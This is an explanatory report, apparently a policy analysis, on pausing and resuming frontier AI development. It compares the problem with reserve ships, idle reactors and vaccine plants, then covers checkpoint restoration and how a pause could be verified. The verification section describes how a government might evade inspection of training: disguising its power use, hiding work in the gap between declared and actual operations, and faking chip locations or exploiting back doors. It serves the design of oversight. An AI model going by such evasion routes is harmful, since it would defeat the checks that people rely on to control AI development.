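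The command accepted some of these findings but disputed others. It argued that a "major" defect did not necessarily stop a ship from sailing. It said a technical expert had judged the Benavidez still fit for its mission after inspectors found sheared turbocharger bolts. The auditors asked for that judgement in writing but did not receive it. The 2019 test suggests that both sides were partly right. Sheared turbocharger bolts on another ship, the USNS Fisher, limited it to 18 knots but did not stop it from sailing.

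Three of the 15 ships were available more often than the command had reported, so the errors look more like poor record-keeping than deliberate exaggeration. The Maritime Administration's contractors also used a different definition of "available". One of its ships was listed as available for 99 days with a defect that would have disqualified it under Military Sealift Command's rules. Parties to an AI pause could similarly disagree about readiness if each defined "ready to resume" for itself.

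### What happened after the bad result

The government repeated the exercise in August 2021 on a smaller scale. It called 18 of 54 ships, and 15 sailed. A hurricane held back two of the others, and Mercogliano could not find out why the third stayed in port. Pandemic quarantine rules extended the preparations beyond five days, so the result is hard to compare with 2019. The ships again loaded no cargo. A week after the exercise, Transportation Command had not published the results.

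Despite the testing, the fleet also remained old, with reserve ships averaging over 40 years. In 2018 the Navy had planned to extend the lives of 31 ships, buy about 26 used ones and build new ones. By February 2025 it had extended six, bought seven and started building none, according to DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). Officials said that extending an old ship's life was increasingly expensive and typically did not make it readier, partly because some parts were no longer available in a reasonable time. Congress limited how many foreign-built ships the Navy could buy, and American yards don't normally build the type it needs. The Navy rejected the report's conclusion that it had been unable to renew the fleet and said the work was continuing.

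*Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026), the testimony of Transportation Command's head, reports that 14 ships left the reserve in fiscal 2025 and 2026 and that 11 more are due to retire between 2027 and 2031. Ships that the Army had used to store equipment abroad have filled the gap for now. Retiring the worst ships may raise the share of the fleet that is ready while making the fleet smaller.

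Nobody outside the fleet can say how ready it is today. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* describes the condition of the many ships that have not sailed recently as a major unknown. More surprise tests would reduce the uncertainty but also tire out the mariners. The head of the Maritime Administration told Congress in June that he was looking for ways to reduce this strain (Carmel 2026, *Statement of Captain Stephen M. Carmel*). He added that for many years nobody had examined the whole system of ships, ports and transport as the mobilisation exercise Nifty Nugget did in 1978.

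### Standby capacity that earns its keep

Through the Maritime Security Program, the government also pays the owners of up to 60 working American-flagged commercial ships a yearly sum in return for a promise to carry military cargo in a crisis. The administration has requested $400.5 million for fiscal 2027, or just under $7 million per ship, which is a little more than half the yearly cost of an idle reserve ship. The crews stay in practice on ordinary voyages. Reed testified that a similar scheme for aircraft, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, has 29 airlines under contract and gives the military access to 253 aircraft.

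Such schemes are vulnerable because they depend on trade. Carmel said the ships need the payment, commercial cargo and government cargo to stay in business, but that government cargo has fallen significantly. He blamed this partly on conflicting priorities between the commercial ships and the reserve fleet. For example, the reserve ship Cape Island carried about 340 vehicles, containers and other items to an exercise in Thailand in February 2026, according to DVIDS's *MSC Delivers Gear in Support of Cobra Gold 2026* (2026). Such a voyage gives a reserve crew excellent practice, but it may take cargo from a commercial ship whose owner needs the income.

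During an AI pause, data centres could similarly earn money by running existing models for customers. That would keep the chips working and the operators in practice, but it would exercise few of the skills needed for a large training run.

### Restarting reactors

With nuclear power stations, a regulator can also refuse a restart. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and all of them were idle by May 2012. Two restarted and ran until September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Each reactor had to meet new safety rules, pass a review by the new Nuclear Regulation Authority and, in practice, win local consent. By early 2026, 15 had restarted.

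Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had operated the Fukushima plant, spent roughly 1.2 trillion yen (about $8 billion) on safety work at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The plant's Unit 6 restarted in January 2026 after almost 14 years idle. Most of that time went on construction, reviews and politics, so the delay is a poor measure of how long engineers need to restart an idle reactor.

The first weeks of operation often exposed faults that years of inspection had missed. At Sendai 1, the first reactor to return under the new rules, seawater leaked into the steam turbine's cooling system within ten days. At Onagawa 2, a measuring device jammed within a week of the 2024 restart, and the company had to shut the reactor down. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an alarm sounded as operators were withdrawing control rods. TEPCO stopped the reactor soon after starting it and waited until February to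 try again. These faults were minor, but measuring restart time only up to the reactor's first start would leave them out.

By then many operators had never run a live reactor. Their companies trained them on simulators and sent some to coal- and gas-fired power stations, where they could at least experience the heat, noise and vibration of a working plant. In America, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter and pass regular tests to keep an active licence. An operator who falls behind must work 40 hours under supervision before taking charge again. A simulator can't replace those shifts, so a plant that stays shut for long eventually loses its active operators.

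Palisades, an 800-megawatt reactor in Michigan, is a harder case because its owner closed it in May 2022 and sold it to Holtec for dismantling, so nobody had a reason to maintain it for a restart. Holtec then decided to reopen it, which no American company had done with a reactor at that stage. The federal government offered a loan of up to $1.52 billion, and Michigan provided $300 million. Holtec had to hire hundreds of people, restore the control-room simulator and retrain operators.

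In 2024, inspections found signs of cracking in more than 1,000 tubes in the steam generators, which transfer heat from the reactor to the turbine circuit. Holtec repaired tubes by fitting sleeves inside them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission returned the plant to operating status in August 2025, but Holtec missed its target of restarting the reactor by the end of that year. After three and a half years of closure, a plant that had been working needed reconstruction costing well over $1 billion.

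### Vaccine plants that waited for a pandemic

In 2012 the US health department signed contracts with three groups to build or expand vaccine plants and keep them available for emergencies. Emergent BioSolutions had a plant in Baltimore, the drug company Novartis had one in North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System was to develop capacity in Texas. Each was expected to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain.

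When Covid-19 arrived, the government gave Emergent an order worth about $628 million in June 2020, mostly to reserve manufacturing space. The same month, an official reviewing the Baltimore plant for the government warned that it had too few trained staff and weak quality control. The government went ahead anyway, and Emergent began making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines side by side. Between October 2020 and January 2021, Emergent discarded five batches of the AstraZeneca vaccine because of actual or suspected contamination.

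In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's at Emergent's plant, ruining up to 15 million doses. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected the plant in April, and production stopped for months. The government and Emergent ended their contract that November. In 2022, congressional investigators concluded that Emergent had destroyed or would have to destroy the equivalent of almost 400 million doses.

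Emergent's task was much harder than the one in its original contract. In an emergency that left little time for practice, it had to make two new vaccines at once, quickly and with unfamiliar processes. But the plant had been on call for eight years without having to prove that it could produce an approved vaccine on a large scale. The reserved building existed, but it lacked a skilled workforce when the government needed it.

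The North Carolina plant, which now belongs to the vaccine company CSL Seqirus, made seasonal flu vaccine for sale throughout those years, so its staff had regular practice and the FDA inspected a working production line. In 2024 the government ordered 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine from the company. The order was a modest test, since bird flu vaccine is similar to the plant's normal product. Regular production also kept the plant from switching to Covid vaccines in 2020, because the country still needed its seasonal flu vaccine.

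### Why some readiness held

Real use has the best record of keeping capacity ready in these cases, though they are too few and too different to prove that it causes readiness. The North Carolina plant had regular customers, while the Baltimore plant relied mostly on a contract. The reserve fleet performed much better in 2003 than in 1990–91, after nearly a decade of drills and extra maintenance. Use also exposes faults that inspections can miss, such as a jammed device or an overheating engine.

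Surprise tests are more informative because owners can't borrow crews and parts from elsewhere beforehand, but the tests can still be too easy to pass. Mercogliano noted that in 2021 Transportation Command never activated all the ships of one class, so an idle sister ship was always available for spare parts and perhaps crew. Activating the whole class would have revealed any shortage. The equivalent for AI would be a rehearsal in which every paused developer had to bring back its reassigned engineers in the same week.

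A separate budget keeps money for readiness from being spent on other things. The Maritime Security Program has its own line in the federal budget, and Congress approved between $300 million and $318 million a year for it from 2018 to 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, though it later took back some unspent money. The programme for new reserve ships had to compete with the Navy's other plans, and officials said the Navy ended it because of its cost. Nuclear test readiness also has no budget of its own and is similarly easy to cut. But protected money isn't enough on its own. Emergent's contract was generous, and the Maritime Security Program is now short of cargo.

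Who inspects idle capacity matters most when the inspection finds a problem. The sealift contractors were reporting on their own work, and Military Sealift Command had little reason to look for problems. In 2020 the health department badly needed Emergent's plant to work, which may be why the warning in June did not stop the order. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, does not lose money if a reactor stays shut. It barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. But even an independent inspector can depend on the owner's data. In January 2026 another Japanese company, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly for the review of its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator suspended the review.

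### The case against staying ready

Keeping capacity ready is expensive, and most of the money goes to capacity that is never used. The United States pays about $600 million a year for 51 old ships, or $12 million each, and in 2019 fewer than half of the fleet could do the full job on time. A government might reasonably let an ability lapse and pay to rebuild it later, as the United States in effect did with plutonium pits. This makes more sense if a pause will be long and nobody will need to restart quickly, and much less sense for a country that fears a rival will break the agreement, because that country would have to rebuild when it had the least time.

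Practice can also look like cheating. Transportation Command began its 2019 exercise two days after an attack on Saudi oil plants that the United States blamed on Iran. An Iranian analyst who saw 28 American military transports preparing to sail could easily have concluded that war was coming. A surprise practice training run during an AI pause would cause the same alarm, with better reason, because it would use the forbidden equipment and might produce a more capable model.

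The parties could reduce this danger by letting inspectors choose the rehearsal dates and tell the other governments, but not the engineers, in advance. The inspectors could supervise the rehearsals, as they did at Yongbyon. They would also need to cap the compute and destroy the resulting weights.

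## How would restarting AI development differ from retraining a halted AI system?

To restore a halted AI system, engineers load saved files onto working computers. To restart AI development, a company also needs people who can carry out the next large training run, enough chips and electricity, suppliers, the right to use its data, and willing investors. Restoring the AI system is the easier part of the promise to resume, because files don't age the way reserve ships and idle reactors do, and a long pause would do most of its damage to the organisation.

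### What a saved training run contains

A checkpoint has to include everything that changes during training. The largest parts are the weights and the optimiser state, which is the training algorithm's record of how it has been adjusting each weight. The widely used algorithm AdamW keeps two running averages per weight. One, m, averages the recent slopes of the error, which show which way to move the weight. The other, v, averages the squares of those slopes. Leaving out a small correction that keeps weights from growing too large, each step is

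new weight = old weight − η × m / (√v + ε)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the slopes for a weight keep changing sign, m is small compared with √v, so the weight changes in small steps.

Engineers also need a record of the software settings. The other small parts of a checkpoint are the run's place in the training data, the state of the random number generators and the learning rate schedule. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on adjusting the learning rate automatically, describes a system that restores these along with the weights and the optimiser state. After a deliberate failure, the restored run matched the original to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and read exactly the same text. The models had at most a billion weights. Reinforcement learning is harder to restore, because some machines generate attempts at tasks while others update the weights,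 and the two groups may be out of step. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the machines that update the weights need both their training state and their place in the data.

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The averages m and v add four bytes each, and most developers also keep a more precise four-byte copy of the weights. The total is 12 terabytes, or 14 if the checkpoint also includes the two-byte copy. Published checkpoints fit this arithmetic:

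- Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report about 2 terabytes for 166.7 billion weights, or 12 bytes each.
- Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, reports 1.3 terabytes for 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes each. Lablup is a South Korean company that manages computing clusters.

Developers are already working on larger designs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) tests a training method on a model design with two trillion weights, which would need 24 to 28 terabytes of storage. That still fits on one or two large hard drives, so the cost of storage doesn't justify losing a run.

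Sources disagree about whether the optimiser state is essential. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes when training resumes. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, say that restarting from the weights alone, with the optimiser's averages reset, made no significant difference to their training. They give no figures, but they are describing real training runs. A company that had kept only the weights would probably lose some time but not the whole run.

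### Resuming, further training and starting again

Engineers who resume a training run continue the same computation from where it stopped. If they train a finished model further, they start from its final weights but usually choose new data, a new learning rate and a fresh optimiser state, which changes the model. If they retrain from scratch, they start with random weights and repeat the whole computation, which produces a different model of roughly similar ability.

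Restarting from a checkpoint, training further and retraining from scratch take very different amounts of time. In Lablup's cluster, loading a checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes on average. Further training can take anything from hours to months. Retraining from scratch takes weeks at best. Tao and colleagues reached 858 trillion useful operations per second per chip on 512 chips. At that rate per chip, 100,000 chips would need 16 days for the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations described at the start of this report. In practice, so many chips would work less efficiently and fail often.

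After a long pause, a company might prefer to start a new training run rather than resume its old one. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) describes the "compute multipliers" in Anthropic's prospectus, which are advances that let the company train and run models with fewer resources. If researchers kept finding such advances during a pause, starting a new run would eventually make better use of resources than continuing from an old checkpoint. The checkpoint would stay useful for longer if the pause also stopped research on training methods.

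### What goes wrong when a run restarts

Engineers often restart large runs because hardware fails. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, on up to 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Lablup's log of a smaller run, on 480 chips in late 2025, records 23 abnormal stops, with an average loss of about an hour of progress per stop. Lablup also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every half hour.

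These restarts happen within hours, on the same machines and with the same staff, and many attempts still fail. In Lablup's log, only a third of the series of automatic restart attempts succeeded, and manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. Some restarts also require judgement. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of start-up delays in training, describes industrial teams going back to a checkpoint from before a problem appeared and restarting from it several times to find the cause. Engineers have to decide which checkpoint to trust and what to change, because the saved files don't contain that information.

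Small tests may not reveal what a large run needs. The partners in the South Korean project found a storage bottleneck with 60 machines that had not appeared in tests with two to four. Small experiments during a pause would keep staff in practice but would not prove that a large run would work.

Checkpoints can also be faulty. A save can fail halfway, so Vooturi and colleagues always keep two checkpoints and overwrite the older one. They also found that a defective machine can keep running while producing invalid numbers, which spread into the weights and the saved checkpoints. A developer who stored such a checkpoint without testing it might not discover the fault until the restart.

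Outdated software is a bigger problem after a pause of years than after a pause of hours. Early in the South Korean project, parts of the training software did not yet work with Nvidia's new B200 chips. A developer returning after five years could face the same problem with the chips then on sale. It could avoid this by keeping its old chips and freezing the software, but any security flaws found during the pause would then remain unfixed.

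Repeating the same training recipe does not reliably produce the same model either. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation for the most widely used training software, does not guarantee identical results across versions or types of machine. One cause is that computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. Even a finished model can give different answers on different chips, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The paper presents a method that made the results of one kind of calculation identical on three generations of Nvidia chips.

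Engineers can control most of this variation if they accept slower training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites older work by Chen and colleagues that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, but adds that the cost of retraining makes such checks especially hard for large language models. The differences hardly matter to most customers, but they matter more for safety. A retrained model is a new model and needs new tests, whereas tests of the original still apply to an exact copy running on the same set-up.

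A restored model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. After a six-month pause, this is a minor problem that search tools can make up for. After five years, a developer would want to add a lot of new text, so the resumed training run would differ from the one it had stopped.

Adding new material to an old network may become harder the longer it has trained. In experiments on much smaller networks, Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually got worse at learning new ones. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related effect in a language model with a billion weights. After further training to follow instructions, the version first trained on 3 trillion tokens of text scored over 2% worse on several tests than the version first trained on 2.3 trillion. Both effects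 come from the amount of training, so storing a model for five years does not reduce its ability to learn.

### Promises to keep models restorable

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including research on old models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that the models have interests of their own, and calls the promise "a small and low-cost first step".

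This is the closest thing to a published promise of readiness from an AI company, but it covers only a small part of what a restart needs and doesn't mention optimiser states, training data, software or unfinished runs. It would lapse if the company closed, which could happen in a long pause. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to run the models either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not committing to do the same for every model.

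A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested restarting old models from time to time because the models might want to survive. The commenter thought the computing cost would be negligible unless the old software was hard to install. A company would discover that problem only by trying, so regular restarts are also a good idea for staying ready to resume.

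OpenAI's best-known restoration of a model was a much easier case. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described how unhappy many users were. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, while a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* describes 72 hours of revolt before GPT-4o returned. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

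Willison noted that the August withdrawal applied at least to the consumer apps. OpenAI was probably still running the model for other customers, so it only had to restore a menu option. The episode shows that a company can reverse a withdrawal quickly when paying customers demand it. It offers little evidence about bringing back a model after years, and none about restarting development.

### How long would the organisation last?

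The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before listing its shares, allows rough estimates for one company. The table assumes that a pause starting in January 2027 stops all large training runs but lets the company keep serving customers.

| What the company needs | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 84–92% still there | 49–72% | 17–44% | Assumes that 15–30% leave each year |
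| Chips | In working order | Mostly working, no longer the best | Leases ending, chips outdated | Five-year leases; wear is a guess |
| Cloud contracts | Mostly in force | Mostly in force | Largest still in force | Published end dates |
| Sites and power | Secure | Secure | Probably secure if someone keeps paying | Leases of up to 20 years |
| New chips | Orders still arriving | A wait of 12–18 months if orders lapsed | The same or longer | Current lead times |
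| Data rights | Mostly valid | Some expired | Unknown | No published dates |
| Money | Enough | Probably enough | Not without higher revenue or new terms | Cash, revenue and commitments |

**Staff.** The departure rates are assumptions, and a pause could raise or lower the real rate. Researchers who want to build frontier models might leave for another field or for a country outside the pause. But if every developer had paused, fewer rivals would be trying to hire them. The table also leaves out the skill lost by people who stay. The factory studies of forgetting are only a rough guide to that loss.

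Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at most 18% of its staff on the later date had been there for 21 months or more. This partly suggests that recovery could be quick, because the company has evidently trained newcomers fast. But those newcomers joined a company that was building one model after another, and they worked alongside people who had done it before. After a five-year pause, new recruits would have neither advantage, and the few people who remembered the last large training run would be hard to replace.

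CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic must pay Google for chips until July 2033, Microsoft until May 2033 and Amazon until April 2036. Those contracts would outlast a five-year pause, and Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not it uses the chips. The exception is the computing capacity it rents from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that either side can cancel that contract on 90 days' notice, so xAI, which develops rival models, could take the capacity back early in a pause.

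Chips wear out in use. One chip in Lablup's cluster developed 254 faulty rows of memory in 55 days and corrected them all itself, but then the machine stopped detecting it and staff replaced it. Chips in storage should fail less often, but the table's estimate for them is a guess. Obsolescence is easier to predict. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports five-year leases on the chips Google designs, so many of these leases would expire around the end of a five-year pause. Anthropic also uses three other families of chips, and engineers would have to get the training software working again on each family they needed.

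Power is among the most durable resources, because AI companies sign very long data centre leases. One of Anthropic's, in Kentucky, covers about 401 megawatts for 20 years, and some of its computing commitments last until 2045 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). The supply of new chips is less secure. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Most of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If AI companies cancelled their orders, TSMC would presumably sell the capacity to other customers, and the AI companies would have to queue for it again.

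**Data rights.** A company can store a licensed archive for decades but may lose the right to train on it. The licence may expire, a court may rule against the use, or a legislature may change the law. The published contract figures cover computing but not data, so the estimate for data rights is the weakest in the table.

A short pause might not hurt the company financially. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. At the time, customers wanted more capacity than it could supply, so if it stopped training, it could sell them some of the freed capacity.

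A long pause would be much harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity has arrived. If the pause froze Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, the company would be at least $35 billion short each year, before wages and other costs. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would cover that gap for less than four years. November's share sale would add some time, and the full costs will not begin at once. But revenue could fall if customers moved to a developer outside the pause.

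Investors might want to end the pause sooner. Mowshowitz points out that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them, but those shareholders can still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. He also reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a pause would suspend that plan.

### What can be stored, and what can be proved

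A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. In practice, changing even one bit of the file changes the number. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil language model, reports that fingerprints of the project's data files were taken at launch and matched at every later check. A paused company could similarly give inspectors the fingerprints of its checkpoints without revealing their contents. A match years later would prove that a checkpoint had not changed, but not that it had ever worked.

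A test restore can prove that a saved model works. The Agaram developers converted a saved model to another format and compared the scores that both versions gave to each possible next fragment of text. The scores differed by at most 0.0051, within the limit of 0.018, and the same fragment always scored highest in both. To test an unfinished training run, engineers would load the checkpoint, repeat a few steps from the original log and check whether the errors matched those recorded.

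Such a test needs very little compute. The South Korean run used about 55 million fragments of text per step. For a model with a trillion weights, at the usual six operations per weight per fragment, 100 steps of that size take 3.3 × 10²² operations, or 0.03% of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An agreement could allow such a test without giving anyone a useful head start, provided engineers deleted the results.

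| Item | Can a company store it exactly? | What decays | What can prove that it is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Knowledge becomes outdated | Fingerprint, then test restore |
| Optimiser state | Yes | Its value, if methods improve | Fingerprint, then test restore |
| Training data and place in it | Yes, but not the right to use it | Licences and topicality | Fingerprint for the files only |
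| Random seeds and settings | Yes | Nothing | Fingerprint, then test restore |
| Software | Yes | Its fit with new chips | Test restore |
| Chips | No | Reliability and relative speed | Test restore, for the chips it uses |
| Sites, power and cloud contracts | No | Time left on the contracts | Documents and inspection |
| Staff know-how | Only partly, in documents | People leave or lose practice | A full rehearsal |
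| Suppliers and investors | No | Capacity and willingness to pay | Neither method |
| AI agents | Yes, with their tools and records | Permission to use them | Fingerprint, then test tasks |

A company could pass every file test in the table and still be unable to restart. *Agaram 2.5B* and *SOLAR* tested restores while the original team and machines were still in place. A more informative test would be to give the files to engineers who had not worked on the original run and time how long they took to restart it. This would test the documents and the new staff as well as the checkpoint, but it would still miss faults that appear only when training runs on thousands of chips.

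### Do AI agents change the answer?

Nuclear laboratories lose know-how when people retire, but AI companies now also have know-how in their models. According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code people had to correct. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a more informative measure. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and worked with people on more than 90% of it, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

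A stored model keeps its skills as long as someone keeps the file. If Claude can debug a training run today, a copy will still be able to debug the same kind of run in 2031, and the company can run thousands of copies at once. Agents also leave records. Anthropic's platform screened more than a billion agent decisions in August, and a company that kept logs of such decisions would have a much more complete record of how it built a model than any weapons laboratory has of its tests.

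The company would need to keep the logs, code and tools as well as the weights, because a model doesn't automatically remember the work it has done and its successors would need those records. An agent also can't help restart the computers it runs on, so the company would need to keep at least a small cluster running, with people who could manage without the agent.

Those people may already be getting out of practice. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code himself for more than two months. The Decoder reported that by June another employee had gone about five months. Neither example shows that anyone has lost a skill. Engineers who direct and review agents also practise judgement, which may matter more in a large training run than typing code. But a company that wants to know whether its staff can still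 work without agents should test them before a pause starts.

The terms of a pause might forbid using the agents. Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models is a mild example. A stricter pause could forbid all AI help with AI development, because many supporters of a pause fear that help. Losing it would be a large setback. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April, Claude's internal work has been worth more at customer prices than the company's wage bill, excluding pay in shares.

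The effect on restart time is harder to estimate. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but much of that code may add little. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* cites a METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If so, a company restarting without agents would work at about half its former pace, and probably more slowly at first, because its staff have organised their work around the agents.

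An agreement could allow agents to keep old software working and run test restores, but forbid them to improve models. This would be hard to enforce, since an agent that repairs training code can also make it more efficient. Limiting the work to one older model and letting inspectors read its logs would reduce the problem.

How much agents could help a company stay ready to resume would also depend on why the parties had paused. If they stopped because chips were scarce or the rules were not ready, agents could safely do much of the work. If they stopped because they did not trust the models, they would have good reason to keep those models away from the code that trains their successors. The company would then need enough people who can restart development by hand, and would have to pay them to practise throughout the pause.

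## Could a pause in AI development be verified, and for how long?

Inspectors could already verify much of an AI pause if governments let them into the data centres. Secret research would be much harder to detect. The longer a pause lasted, the less time inspectors would have to find a violation before it became decisive.

The fullest published plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions.

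### Counting chips

The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. For permitted runs above 10²², developers would have to disclose their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Outsiders can't see how many operations a developer has used, so inspectors would start with the chips. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would have 120 days to register such groups and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They could keep large data centres, but might have to move smaller groups of chips into monitored buildings and use them remotely.

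Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table extends their calculation to larger hidden clusters and to a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a plausible amount for training a frontier model. The second column gives their view of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| Hidden H100s | Could governments find them? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
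|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | With difficulty | 2 years | 240 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with difficulty | 4 months | 38 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 5 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 2 weeks |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in under two weeks, but would need about four years to complete a frontier training run. Smaller clusters are harder to find, but their slower training also makes them less dangerous, as long as training methods don't improve.

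New AI chips are easier to track than those already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. Satellite images can show a large new building, but probably not whether it is an AI data centre or another kind of data centre.

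### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. A data centre's power use, for example, is weak evidence on its own, because such a government could disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted training perhaps 20% more slowly.

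The simplest method is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm this from the power supply, but a shutdown also stops every useful service the chips provide.

A less costly method is to limit the data links between groups of chips. When many groups train one model together, they regularly exchange updates for all its weights. Each exchange is 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, whereas an answer to a customer is usually a few kilobytes of text. Over a link of 25 gigabits a second, one exchange would take about 11 minutes, so a frontier run with several hundred thousand exchanges would take more than seven years. Inspectors could enforce such a limit with special network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. However, researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, which would make the limit less effective.

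Developers could also keep a record of everything their chips do. Inspectors would pick short segments of a declared training run, repeat them in a separate data centre and compare the results. They would then add up the verified work to see whether enough chip time was left over for a secret run. The sum is never exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer might declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a dishonest one could hide other work in the difference.

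The most ambitious method is to seal a small secure computer next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if opened. The computer could report or restrict what the chip does, and inspectors might not need to know where the chip is.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop:

| Method | What it can show | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
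| Chip register and counts | Where declared chips are | Under 1 year | Misses undeclared chips |
| Switching chips off | That no training is happening | Under 1 year | Stops useful services too |
| Limits on data links | That separate groups aren't training together | Under 1 year | New training methods |
| Tracking key experts | Possible secret projects | Under 1 year | Intrusive, and people can lie |
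| Perimeter checks | That chips aren't leaving | Under 2 years | Needs constant access |
| Power-use profiles | That chips are doing approved work | Under 2 years | Inspectors must first see the code |
| Repeating declared work | That the records are true | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | A stolen key can fake the location |
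| Secure add-on computers | What each chip is doing | 2–5 years | Possible hidden back doors |

They concluded that most methods were not ready, but that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a secure chip. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security built into chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

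The most recent survey, by Chinese and Western researchers, is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It divides verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that their maturity varies. Oversight would include inspections. Proof could mean using cryptography to show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already do this without revealing a model's weights. Lawfare, an American legal publication, has argued that the US and Chinese governments could verify a treaty this way without exposing their secrets.

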